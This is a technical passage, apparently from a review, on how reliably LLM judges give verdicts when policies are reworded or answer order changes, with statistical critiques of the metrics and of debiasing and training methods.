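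The higher figure also treats rewrites and repeats differently. An unreadable reply to a rewrite counts as a flip, but an unreadable reply to a repeat removes the record from the repeat flip rate. If Gemini breaks the format about as often with the original policy, the rewrites may not be causing most of these failures. A fairer method would treat "unreadable" as a third outcome for both. The tester could then measure separately whether rewording makes formatting failures more common and whether it changes readable verdicts.

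Either way, a judge that returns no usable verdict in a fifth of its replies is a practical problem. The remedy is a better parser or output format, rather than a judge that interprets policies more consistently.

### From a strict policy to a lenient one

A judge that ignores the policy and applies its own idea of safety to the agent's record could get a perfect score on all the equivalent rewrites, because its verdict wouldn't depend on how the rules are worded. Weng and colleagues therefore pair the invariance test with a directional one, in which the policy's meaning changes and the verdicts should change too. Dev and colleagues use the same pairing for edits to the answer.

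The strict and lenient policies cover the same six kinds of behaviour. Under the strict one, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user has authorized that exact recipient, and the judge should answer "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient one, sharing is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorize it or that it causes significant harm, and the judge should lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Moving from strict to lenient should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones and almost never do the reverse.

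Each judge saw 200 ASSEBench records, of which 150 were clear and 50 ambiguous for the four small judges.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Changed, clear records | Changed, ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 | – | – |
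| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 31.3% | 34.0% |

The four small judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, and only one change in the whole table was in the wrong direction. If a judge ignored the policy, its verdicts would change only through noise, which would go in both directions. All five judges therefore respond to the policy.

It is much less certain that the judges changed the right verdicts. According to the human labels, the verdicts on all 50 ambiguous records should change between the two standards, and none of the verdicts on the 150 clear records should. Claude changed its verdict on 34% of the ambiguous records and 31% of the clear ones, so it barely distinguished them. DeepSeek changed its verdict on more than two thirds of the clear records.

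The human labels are an imperfect comparison here, because Luo and colleagues' experts applied the strict and lenient standards only to records they had already flagged as borderline, and those standards were worded differently from Weng and colleagues' policies. An expert who had to answer "unsafe" whenever in doubt might have relabelled some of the clear records too. Still, a judge could get perfect directionality just by answering "unsafe" more often when a policy sounds strict. To rule this out, people would have to label the same records under the two policies the judges were given.

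In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) did have a correct label for every item under each policy, and their results were much less encouraging. They tested 13 judges on user requests. One changed policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On 779 requests in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. Removing the original policy from the prompt hardly affected accuracy, so the judges had apparently relied on their own standard of safety.

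The team then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" and removed all mention of safety, but kept the definitions the same. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before. This means they could apply the new rules, but did so less often when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

These results are compatible with the large changes in the strict-to-lenient test. Weng and colleagues told their judges how to settle doubtful cases, and a judge can follow that instruction while still treating the same topics as dangerous. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to change which topics they treat as dangerous. Judges also start from different thresholds. When Luo and colleagues gave judges one fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with the lenient human labels more often than with the strict ones (90% against 78%), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite (74% against 83%). A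 directional test should therefore include changes that go against a judge's default tendency, such as a rule that permits something usually forbidden.

### Do judges confuse the two kinds of change?

Weng and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that judges react to real policy changes and to meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. The next table compares the strict-to-lenient change with the equivalent rewrite that affected each judge most, without subtracting the repeat flip rate from either.

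| Judge | Strict to lenient | Worst equivalent rewrite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 9.5% | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 14.1% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 7.1% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 11.5% | 3.0 |

Even in this comparison, which favours the paper's claim, the real change flipped 3 to 6.5 times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrite. Averaging the equivalent rewrites or subtracting noise would widen the gap for every judge.

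A narrower claim has better support. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" is a real but modest change, and the judges changed their verdicts about as often after it as after rewrites that should have had no effect. Claude's excess was 4.9% for weaker obligations and 6.4% for moved exceptions, and Gemini's was 6.1% and 6.6%. DeepSeek changed fewer verdicts under weaker obligations than on repeats. If someone softens one line of a policy and a few per cent of verdicts change, they can't assume that the softer rule caused it, because rearranging the clauses might have changed as many.

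Irrelevant additions can have a similar effect. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review dates to the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts, and the other small judges changed 2.5% to 5.0%. These figures include noise, and subtracting the repeat flip rate leaves about 4% for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for DeepSeek. Most of the changes were from "safe" to "unsafe", so the judges may have treated the official-looking notes as a sign of strictness.

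### The share of "unreasonable" flips

Weng and colleagues also ask whether flips are concentrated on ambiguous records, where some instability is understandable. They call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite. Between 18% and 43% of the small judges' flips were unreasonable, as were 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. They infer from this that a substantial part of published safety scores reflects the wording of the policy. But these percentages are shares of the flips, and fewer than one in ten verdicts flipped under the equivalent rewrites.

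The share also includes repeat noise. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than repeats did, so there is no evidence that the wording caused any of its flips, yet 31% of them count as unreasonable.

The 31% is the share of flips that would be unreasonable if a judge's flips were pure noise, spread evenly over all records and all five rewrites. Three of the five rewrites are equivalent, so the expected unreasonable share is three fifths of the share of clear records in the sample.

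| Judge | Clear records in sample | Expected from evenly spread noise | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 150 of 500 | 18% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 of 200 | 30% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 of 200 | 30% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150 of 300 | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 of 200 | 30% | 31% |

Four of the five reported shares are within a point of what evenly spread noise would produce, so the measure mostly reflects the make-up of the sample. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share because its sample has proportionally fewer clear records. The flips are not necessarily all noise, since flips caused by wording could be spread just as evenly. Only DeepSeek's 43% stands out, and Weng and colleagues attribute it to moved exceptions.

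The excess flip rate on clear records is a better measure because it subtracts repeat noise. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude, 3.7% for DeepSeek and about 6.5% for Gemini's readable replies. Equivalent rewrites therefore changed only a few per cent of verdicts on clear records. For the first three judges, the excess rate on ambiguous records was almost the same as on clear records.

### The Policy Invariance Score

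Weng and colleagues combine the three tests into a Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - S\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\,]\bigr), \qquad S = 5.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites (set to zero if negative), $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the unreasonable share. The best possible score is 1. On the paper's scale, a judge is robust at 0.8 or above, moderate from 0.6, fragile from 0.4 and unreliable below that.

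For Claude, the three terms in the brackets are $0.4 \times 0.036 = 0.014$, zero and $0.3 \times 0.31 = 0.093$, so the unreasonable share accounts for 87% of the deduction. It is also the largest term for most of the other judges, because $U$ is typically 20% or 30% while $\Delta$ is only a few per cent. $\Delta$ therefore has little effect on the score, despite its higher weight of 0.4.

| Judge | Deduction before scaling | Part due to $U$ | Score with $S=1$ | Score with $S=5$ |
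|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.143 | 0.129 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Gemini, unreadable replies left out | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Gemini, unreadable replies as flips | 0.195 | 0.088 | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The ranking is therefore misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol does better than GPT-5.4-mini on equivalent rewrites and on direction, but scores lower (0.54 against 0.70) because its sample had more clear records. If GPT-5.4-mini's noise were evenly spread, its unreasonable share on the other judges' sample would be 30% and its score would be about 0.52.

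The scale $S$ does not affect the judges' order, but it determines how far apart they appear. Weng and colleagues chose $S=5$ so that the worst result would land near zero, then described the judges as differing by more than a factor of 20. With $S=1$, the same judges range from 0.81 to 0.94, and all would count as robust. They also tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini nearly always came first among the four small judges. This shows that the ranking does not depend much on the weights, but the test can't reveal a problem with $U$ itself. They acknowledge that the weights reflect their own judgment and propose fitting them in future to the harm real errors cause.

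A more serious flaw is that the score leaves out how many verdicts change between the strict and lenient policies. Suppose a judge ignores the policy almost completely and changes one verdict out of 200, from "unsafe" to "safe". If it never flips otherwise, $\Delta$ and $U$ are zero, $R$ is 1, and the judge gets a perfect score, even though the directional test was meant to catch judges that ignore the policy. If it changes no verdicts at all, $R$ is undefined. Including the share of required changes that the judge makes, as Alloula and colleagues do, would correct this.

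The Judge Card, the reporting form that accompanies the score, is more useful than the score itself. It lists the excess flip rate for each rewrite, the repeat flip rate, the strict-to-lenient flips in each direction and the number of unreadable replies. It also records the model version, the policy, the output format and the date of the test. These details matter because results can change with the policy or over time. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the team repeated the test later, and was 0.66 with the second policy. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four small judges under the first policy (1.1%) and the highest under the second (6.1%). Claude's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Weng and colleagues therefore advise testing a judge with the policy it will apply.

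## Averaging over orders and other variants

When a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the answers, testers usually keep the judge and repair its output. Four repairs are common:

- **Average the orders.** The tester gives x a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss in each order, and takes the mean. If the judge returns probabilities, the tester can average those instead.
- **Call a disagreement a tie.** If the judge picks x in one order and y in the other, neither wins.
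- **Keep only consistent pairs.** The tester drops every pair on which the judge changed its choice.
- **Take a majority over permutations.** With more than two variants, such as the 24 orders of four options, the tester takes the most frequent choice.

With plain verdicts, averaging and the tie rule give a reversed pair the same score, 0.5. They can differ when the judge picks x in one order and declares a tie in the other, because the average is then 0.75.

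### Why an averaged preference always passes the swap test

Let $f(x,y)$ be the probability that the judge picks the first answer when x comes first and y second. The averaged preference for x over y is $q(x,y)$, and exchanging the two answers gives

$$q(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x,y) + 1 - f(y,x)\bigr],$$
$$q(y,x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(y,x) + 1 - f(x,y)\bigr] = 1 - q(x,y).$$

The preference for x is therefore the same whichever answer the tester lists first. The proof requires no assumptions about $f$, so it holds even for a judge that ignores both answers. A perfect swap score for an averaged result gives no information about the judge that produced it.

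Very different judges can also end up with the same average:

| Judge | Picks x when x is first | Picks x when x is second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Unbiased and undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unbiased, leans towards x | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Sure of x in one order, undecided in the other | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A tester can still tell the first two judges apart by their individual verdicts. The judge that follows position gives every pair a score of 0.5. The undecided judge picks the same answer in both orders on half of the pairs, so half of its scores are 0 or 1. Averaging over many pairs removes this difference.

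### A panel that reversed most of its verdicts

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. They used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family judged answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. Across the four judges, the winner changed in 55.4% of answer pairs when the order was swapped.

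Each family judged 1,164 pairs, so the reversal rates also show how many pairs would be left after dropping the reversed ones:

| Judge | Pairs reversed | Pairs left | Share of all pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 247 | 12% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 542 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | 613 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | 674 | 32% |

Gemma's reversal rate is far above the 50% that noise alone could produce. A judge could reach this rate by ignoring the answers and picking the first one about 88% of the time. It could also do so by always picking the first answer on 79% of pairs and choosing by content on the rest, which would make it pick the first answer 89% of the time overall. The second description is probably closer to the truth, because Gemma gave its own family's answers 54.3% support after averaging, and a judge that followed position alone would have given them 50%.

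That 54.3% understates how strongly Gemma preferred those answers when its verdict was stable. A reversed pair scores 0.5 whatever the judge thinks of the answers, so

$$\text{measured support} - 0.5 = (1 - r)\,(\text{support on the other pairs} - 0.5),$$

where $r$ is the share of pairs reversed. If Gemma reversed as often on pairs with its own family's answers as on others, its support for them on the remaining pairs was about 70%. Counterbalancing, which means showing every pair in both orders, reduced a 20-point preference to 4 points.

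The same shrinkage affects the paper's main result. On average, judges gave their own family's answers 55.1% support and other families' answers 48.3%, a difference of 6.7 points when computed from unrounded figures. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent pairs, the difference rose to 21.1 points. They rightly don't treat the higher figure as a correction. If every judge had kept the same share of its pairs for every family, removing the reversed pairs would have raised the difference to only about 15 points (6.7 divided by 0.446). The rest of the increase must come from a change in which pairs and judges count.

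Counterbalancing can also distort the comparison between families. Awuni and colleagues report that Gemma prefers its own family by 8.4 points, the difference between the support Gemma's answers received from Gemma (54.3%) and from the other judges (45.9%). But if Gemma had chosen by position alone, it would have given those answers 50% support, and the same comparison would still have shown a preference of about 4 points. The panel-wide figure avoids this problem because a judge that chooses by position alone gives 50% support both to its own family and to all the others.

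### Which pairs a consistency filter keeps

Filtering also favours easy pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. The small model Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs. This figure was 9% for the hardest quarter of pairs, whose texts were ranked closest together, and 46% for the easiest quarter, whose texts were ranked furthest apart. About half of the pairs left after filtering would therefore come from the easiest quarter and a tenth from the hardest. With GPT-5.4-mini, which was consistent on 80% of pairs, those shares would be 30% and 21%.

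The surviving pairs may show fairly well how the judge handles clear differences, but they are a poor basis for comparing two models of similar quality, because the filter removes most of the evidence about such models. A tester also cannot choose the surviving pairs in advance, because their selection depends on the judge's verdicts.

Keeping the reversed pairs as ties can work surprisingly well for ranking. Gemma-3-4B had low consistency, but its ranking of the texts still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Each text takes part in many comparisons, so a few clear wins and losses are enough to place it roughly. Brocai and Becker note that Gemma still could not order the texts in the middle of the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini did considerably better, with a correlation of 0.83.

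### What a tie can mean

Brocai and Becker treat a reversal as a sign that the two texts were too close for the judge to separate. That is often reasonable, but *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found many reversals that do not look like indecision. Its judges compared search results by relevance, and between 24% and more than 45% of pairs were counted as ties because the verdict reversed with the order. On about three quarters of these pairs, the judge was more than 95% confident in both verdicts. Averaging makes these pairs look evenly balanced, although the judge did not rate them as close in either order.

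A tie that the judge itself declares can also be right or wrong. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations and source labels. They distinguish ties between equivalent answers, ties where people are also unsure, and ties where one answer is better. On 91 of 100 pairs in one test set, two annotators agreed that the answer without citations was better because it gave a more complete chain of evidence. Stricter prompts stopped judges from rewarding citations, but also made them declare ties on some of these pairs. Averaging can hide a clear preference in the same way, although it creates ties by arithmetic rather than through a prompt.

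How much a tie matters depends on how the verdict is used. In a ranking built from many comparisons, a few extra ties do little harm. But as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* points out, choosing the best of several answers requires a single winner, so a tie for first place leaves the choice to chance.

Some ties can be avoided if the judge returns probabilities. Suppose it picks x with probability 0.95 when x comes first and 0.30 when x comes second. The two verdicts are x and y, a tie, but the average probability of picking x is 0.625, which favours x. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these methods on RewardBench, using Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and counting a tie as half right. Combining the verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, and combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict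 gave 73.1%. Both methods give the same answer when the two orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the orders disagreed.

But forcing a winner from the combined probabilities made the judge's errors more extreme. The mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the average as a probability instead lowered the error to between 0.207 and 0.222, with almost the same accuracy. Averaging cannot break a tie when the judge is equally confident in both directions, which was the case for most of the ties among the search results.

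### When permutation improves accuracy

A majority over permutations helps if the model finds the right answer in most orders and loses it in a few. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, gave models multiple-choice questions in all 24 orders of the options. The results for two models without extra training show what the majority adds:

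| Model and benchmark | Average accuracy over the orders | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 76.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4% | 46.7% |

GPQA consists of very hard science questions, and Llama's 27% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because there was so little knowledge to recover, making 24 calls per question did not improve the result.

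Order matters in pointwise judging too, because the prompt lists the levels of the scale in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rearranged a rubric's five score descriptions, keeping each description with its number. Across their ten arrangements, every score appeared twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%.

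They tested whether averaging over these arrangements brought scores closer to human ratings than ten runs of the ordinary order did, using six judges on a dataset of stories and one of news summaries. Balanced arrangements gave a detectably higher correlation with human ratings in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and a detectably lower correlation in none. The correlation rose by as much as 0.08 for GPT-OSS-20B but only about 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position bias. Ten random arrangements did about as well as the balanced set. Three balanced arrangements gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, while ten runs of one fixed order gave only 8%.

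Some of this improvement may come from finer scores rather than from less position bias. The judges ran at temperature zero, so ten runs of one prompt almost always return the same whole number. Scores from ten different prompts can average to 3.4 or 3.7, and these finer scores may follow human ratings better even if the judge has no position bias. One of the paper's results supports this explanation. Raising the temperature of Qwen3.5-9B increased its correlation with human ratings of stories from 0.22 to 0.31 but left its position bias unchanged.

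The arrangement also affected which of four responses to a prompt the judges scored highest. The top response differed between the fixed order and the balanced average on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since whole-number scoring often gives two responses the same score.

Averaging also removes only the effects of the factors that the tester varies. Xu and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria changed one criterion's average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over different orders of the score descriptions does not remove this effect.

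### Estimating the order effect

Averaging over orders does not measure the order effect. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for each judge and subtracts it. The model is like the one in *BayesJudge*: the log-odds of picking answer $i$ over answer $j$ are $s_i - s_j + b$ when $i$ comes first and $s_i - s_j - b$ when it comes second, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the answers' scores and $b$ is the judge's order effect. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders removes $b$ exactly, but averaging the probabilities does not. For example, if $s_i - s_j = 1$ and $b = 2$, the judge picks $i$ with probability 95% when $i$ comes first and 27% when it comes second. These probabilities average to 61%, but without the order effect the probability would be 73%.

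Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities always pulls a preference towards 50% in this way but never past it, so the favoured answer stays the same. With $u = \tanh((s_i-s_j)/2)$ and $t = \tanh(b/2)$, the distance from 50% shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{1-t^2}{1-u^2t^2}.$$

The factor is 0.48 in the example, but it depends on the pair, so no single set of scores can reproduce all the averaged probabilities exactly. This may matter little in practice, because for many datasets the shrinkage acts much like a change of scale.

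DIAL's main advantage is that it can work without showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares x with y, y with z, and z with x, and the answer named first also comes first in the prompt. Around this loop the differences in score cancel:

$$(s_x - s_y + b) + (s_y - s_z + b) + (s_z - s_x + b) = 3b.$$

Three comparisons, each run in only one order, are therefore enough to determine the order effect. The effect cannot be determined if every model is compared only with the same baseline and the baseline always comes first. Those comparisons form no loops, so a strong baseline cannot be distinguished from a preference for the first position.

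DIAL also learns what the judges agree on and adjusts it with a small number of human comparisons, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They kept five order-sensitive judges and showed only 5% of the pairs in the reversed order. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, and worse again when they added eight artificial judges that followed position alone. DIAL remained stable in both cases. A team that already shows every pair in both orders should gain less from DIAL. Its model gives each judge one order effect for all pairs, although some judges favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others.

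### Why CalibraEval needs an extra term

CalibraEval, the correction from Li and colleagues, learns a function $g$ that converts the judge's raw probability of replying A into a corrected one. It looks for the $g$ that makes verdicts as consistent as possible over three of the four arrangements of positions and letters. Let $s_0$ be the raw probability of A in the usual prompt, $s_1$ the probability after the answers trade places and keep their letters, and $s_2$ the probability after an ordinary swap. For each pair, the function should minimise

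$$[g(s_0)+g(s_2)-1]^2 + [g(s_0)-g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda\,[g(s_0)-g(s_2)]^2.$$

The first term is zero when the corrected preference stays the same under the ordinary swap, and the second is zero when it stays the same under a change of position alone. Both terms are also zero if $g$ always returns 0.5, which would make every judge perfectly consistent but give no information about which response is better.

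The third term prevents this by rewarding a difference between the original and swapped prompts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a constant corrected probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0, while corrected probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have a lower loss of −0.18. But this term rewards decisiveness whether or not the verdict is right. A limit on $g$ provides some protection by ensuring that a higher raw probability of A never becomes a lower corrected one. The correction can therefore move the cut-off between A and B, but it cannot create a preference for a judge that gives A the same probability in every arrangement.

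On RewardBench, the correction raised ChatGPT's chance-corrected consistency from 0.20 to 0.32 and its accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%. For GPT-4o, consistency rose only from 0.826 to 0.833. The accuracy gain is better evidence than the consistency gain, because the method optimises consistency directly, and in the main experiments Li and colleagues fitted $g$ on the same unlabelled pairs they used to measure consistency. They also found that fitting on only a tenth of the pairs gave over 85% of the improvement for ChatGPT. After fitting, the method uses one judge call per pair, half as many as averaging.

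### Training a judge to ignore order

Developers can also train the judge. The simplest method is to include each training pair in both orders, with the label adjusted to match. A judge that always picks the first answer is then wrong on half of the examples, so ordinary training for correctness discourages this bias.

The method from Zheng and colleagues, Permutation-Aware GRPO, adds an explicit reward for agreement. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The new version puts the replies to both orders into one group, so a reply has to do well compared with the replies to either order. Each reply earns +1 or −1 for correctness and +1 or −1 for agreeing with its counterpart in the other order. Leaving out small rewards for format and length, one reply per order gives these totals:

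| Verdicts in the two orders | Correctness | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and right | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Wrong and wrong | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Right and wrong | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The judge therefore gets a higher reward for being wrong twice than for being right once. Halving the weight on agreement would make the two rewards equal. In the experiments, Llama-3.1-8B had slightly higher accuracy on MT-Bench with a weight of 0.5 than with a weight of 2 (78.0% against 76.5%), but slightly lower consistency (86.4% against 88.6%).

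At the standard weight of 1, training changed Llama's verdicts on MT-Bench as follows:

| Training | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Inconsistent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 3% | 75% | 60% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 65% | 15% | 19% | 76% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 72% | 16% | 12% | 78% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, which treats each order as a separate example. The permutation-aware version added 7 points of consistency and 2 points of accuracy. But on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the permutation-aware version made Qwen3-32B slightly more consistent than ordinary GRPO did (75.2% against 74.2%) and less accurate (59.4% against 61.4%).

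Passing the swap test also became a weaker sign of a correct verdict. On MT-Bench, 88% of Llama's consistent verdicts were right before training, compared with 81% after permutation-aware training. The figure was also 81% after ordinary GRPO, so the reward for agreement probably didn't cause the drop. A more likely reason is that the trained judges were also consistent on many harder pairs.

A judge rewarded directly for agreement can earn the reward by reading the answers carefully, but also by following any rule that ignores order, such as always preferring the longer answer. Paraphrase-regularised training carries a similar risk. High consistency on the trained test then shows mainly that training succeeded, so a tester needs other tests to find out what the judge learned.

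Zheng and colleagues ran two such tests. Their training always moved an answer's position and letter together, so the tests changed only one at a time. On PreferenceBench, Llama's consistency was 87.2% on the ordinary swap, but only 62.8% when just the letters changed and 66.9% when just the order changed. On MT-Bench the differences were small: 88.0% on the ordinary swap, 92.2% when just the letters changed and 85.1% when just the order changed. The judge had learned something more general than the ordinary swap, but its ordinary-swap score on PreferenceBench greatly overstated how general it was.

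### What to report beside an averaged result

Two judges can give a model the same averaged score for very different reasons:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks x in both orders | 60% | 20% |
| Picks y in both orders | 40% | 0% |
| Reverses | 0% | 80% |
| Averaged support for x | 60% | 60% |

A reader can tell them apart only if the report gives the raw flip rate, ideally split into pairs where the judge picked the first position twice and pairs where it picked the second position twice. Awuni and colleagues include the reversal rate among their basic checks for any panel of judges.

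The report should also separate ties the judge declared from ties the repair created. Judges in their panel declared a tie in only 3.4% of verdicts, but after averaging, 62% of outcomes were not clear wins or losses. They excluded a fifth model, Falcon 40B, partly because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts, but kept Gemma, although averaging turned 79% of its pairs into ties. For prompts that suppress bias, Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how much bias went away together with the real differences the judge can still detect, the ties and the cost.

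Each variant adds to the cost because it needs another call to the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* queries each pair in both orders as standard, which doubles the number of calls, and using ten rubric arrangements multiplies the number by ten. If a team needs only an overall win rate, it can show each pair once and put each model first in half of the pairs. This cancels a constant lean towards one position without extra calls, but individual verdicts can still depend on order, and the team can't calculate a flip rate. To estimate that rate, it could run both orders on a random sample of the pairs.

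## Average flip rates and the worst rewording

When a tester publishes a single flip rate averaged over several rewordings and many items, readers cannot tell whether one rewording caused most of the flips, or whether the flips all fell on the same few items. Four quantities help to separate these cases. For $N$ items and $k$ rewordings, let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if rewording $j$ changes the verdict on item $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if the verdict on item $i$ is correct under wording $j$ and 0 otherwise, counting the original as one of the wordings.

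| Quantity | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | Average over all items and rewordings | $\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_i\sum_j F_{ij}$ |
| Worst-rewording flip rate | Flip rate of the rewording that flips the most items | $\max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_{ij}$ |
| Any-flip rate | Share of items that at least one rewording flips | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j F_{ij}$ |
| Worst-wording accuracy | Accuracy when each item gets the wording that is worst for it | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j C_{ij}$ |

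The worst-rewording flip rate can't exceed the any-flip rate, because every item that the worst rewording flips is an item that at least one rewording flips. The mean can't exceed the worst, and the number of different items that flip can't exceed the total number of flips. So

$$\text{mean} \le \text{worst rewording} \le \text{any-flip} \le k \times \text{mean}.$$

### Five rewordings that each flip 5% of items

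Suppose a tester tries five rewordings on 100 items, and each rewording flips five verdicts. The mean flip rate and the worst-rewording flip rate are both 5%. If all five rewordings flip the same five items, the any-flip rate is also 5%. If no two rewordings flip the same item, it is 25%. If each rewording flips items at random, independently of the others, it is about 23% ($1-0.95^5$).

Accuracy can hide this too. Suppose the judge gives yes/no verdicts, 90 of them are correct under the original wording, and the 25 flips fall on 25 different items. If each rewording corrects two wrong verdicts and makes three correct ones wrong, the judge scores 89% under every rewording. But 15 of the 90 originally correct verdicts become wrong under some rewording, and the ten that were originally wrong still count as failures. Worst-wording accuracy is therefore 75%.

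Measuring worst-wording accuracy requires gold labels, but the any-flip rate puts an upper limit on it without them. If the rewordings preserve meaning, every item that flips has at least one wrong verdict, so worst-wording accuracy can't exceed one minus the any-flip rate, which is exactly 75% here.

The any-flip rate cannot fall as the tester adds rewordings, so a rate measured with five rewordings is not comparable with one measured with twenty.

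The worst-rewording rate tends to be exaggerated because it is the highest of several estimates. If five rewordings all have a true flip rate of 5% and the tester measures each on 200 items, the highest result will be about 6.8% on average. A tester can avoid this by choosing the worst rewording on half of the items and measuring its flip rate on the other half. The gap between the average and the worst rate can still be real. In the policy-rewrite study by Weng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a 9.1% excess for moved exceptions, against an average of 3.5%, and that excess was much the same in new data.

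Romanou and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice questions and reported the worst change of each kind. Averaged over six benchmarks, the worst of three types of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.4 points, while the worst of the word-level changes, such as typos, lowered it by 6.5. For GPT-5, the worst type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The worst change was chosen for each benchmark as a whole, so accuracy would be lower still if it were chosen separately for each question. The team ran each test once and acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs.

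### What a sample of rewordings can establish

A tester who tries $n$ random rewordings of an item and sees no flip has learned something about how often such rewordings cause flips. If each one flips the verdict with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no flips is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $q$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

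| Rewordings without a flip | Upper limit on the flip probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The limit applies only to rewordings from the same source as those tested. If a language model wrote the tested rewordings, the limit covers how often that model's paraphrases would flip the verdict, but not how often a hurried engineer's terse rewordings would.

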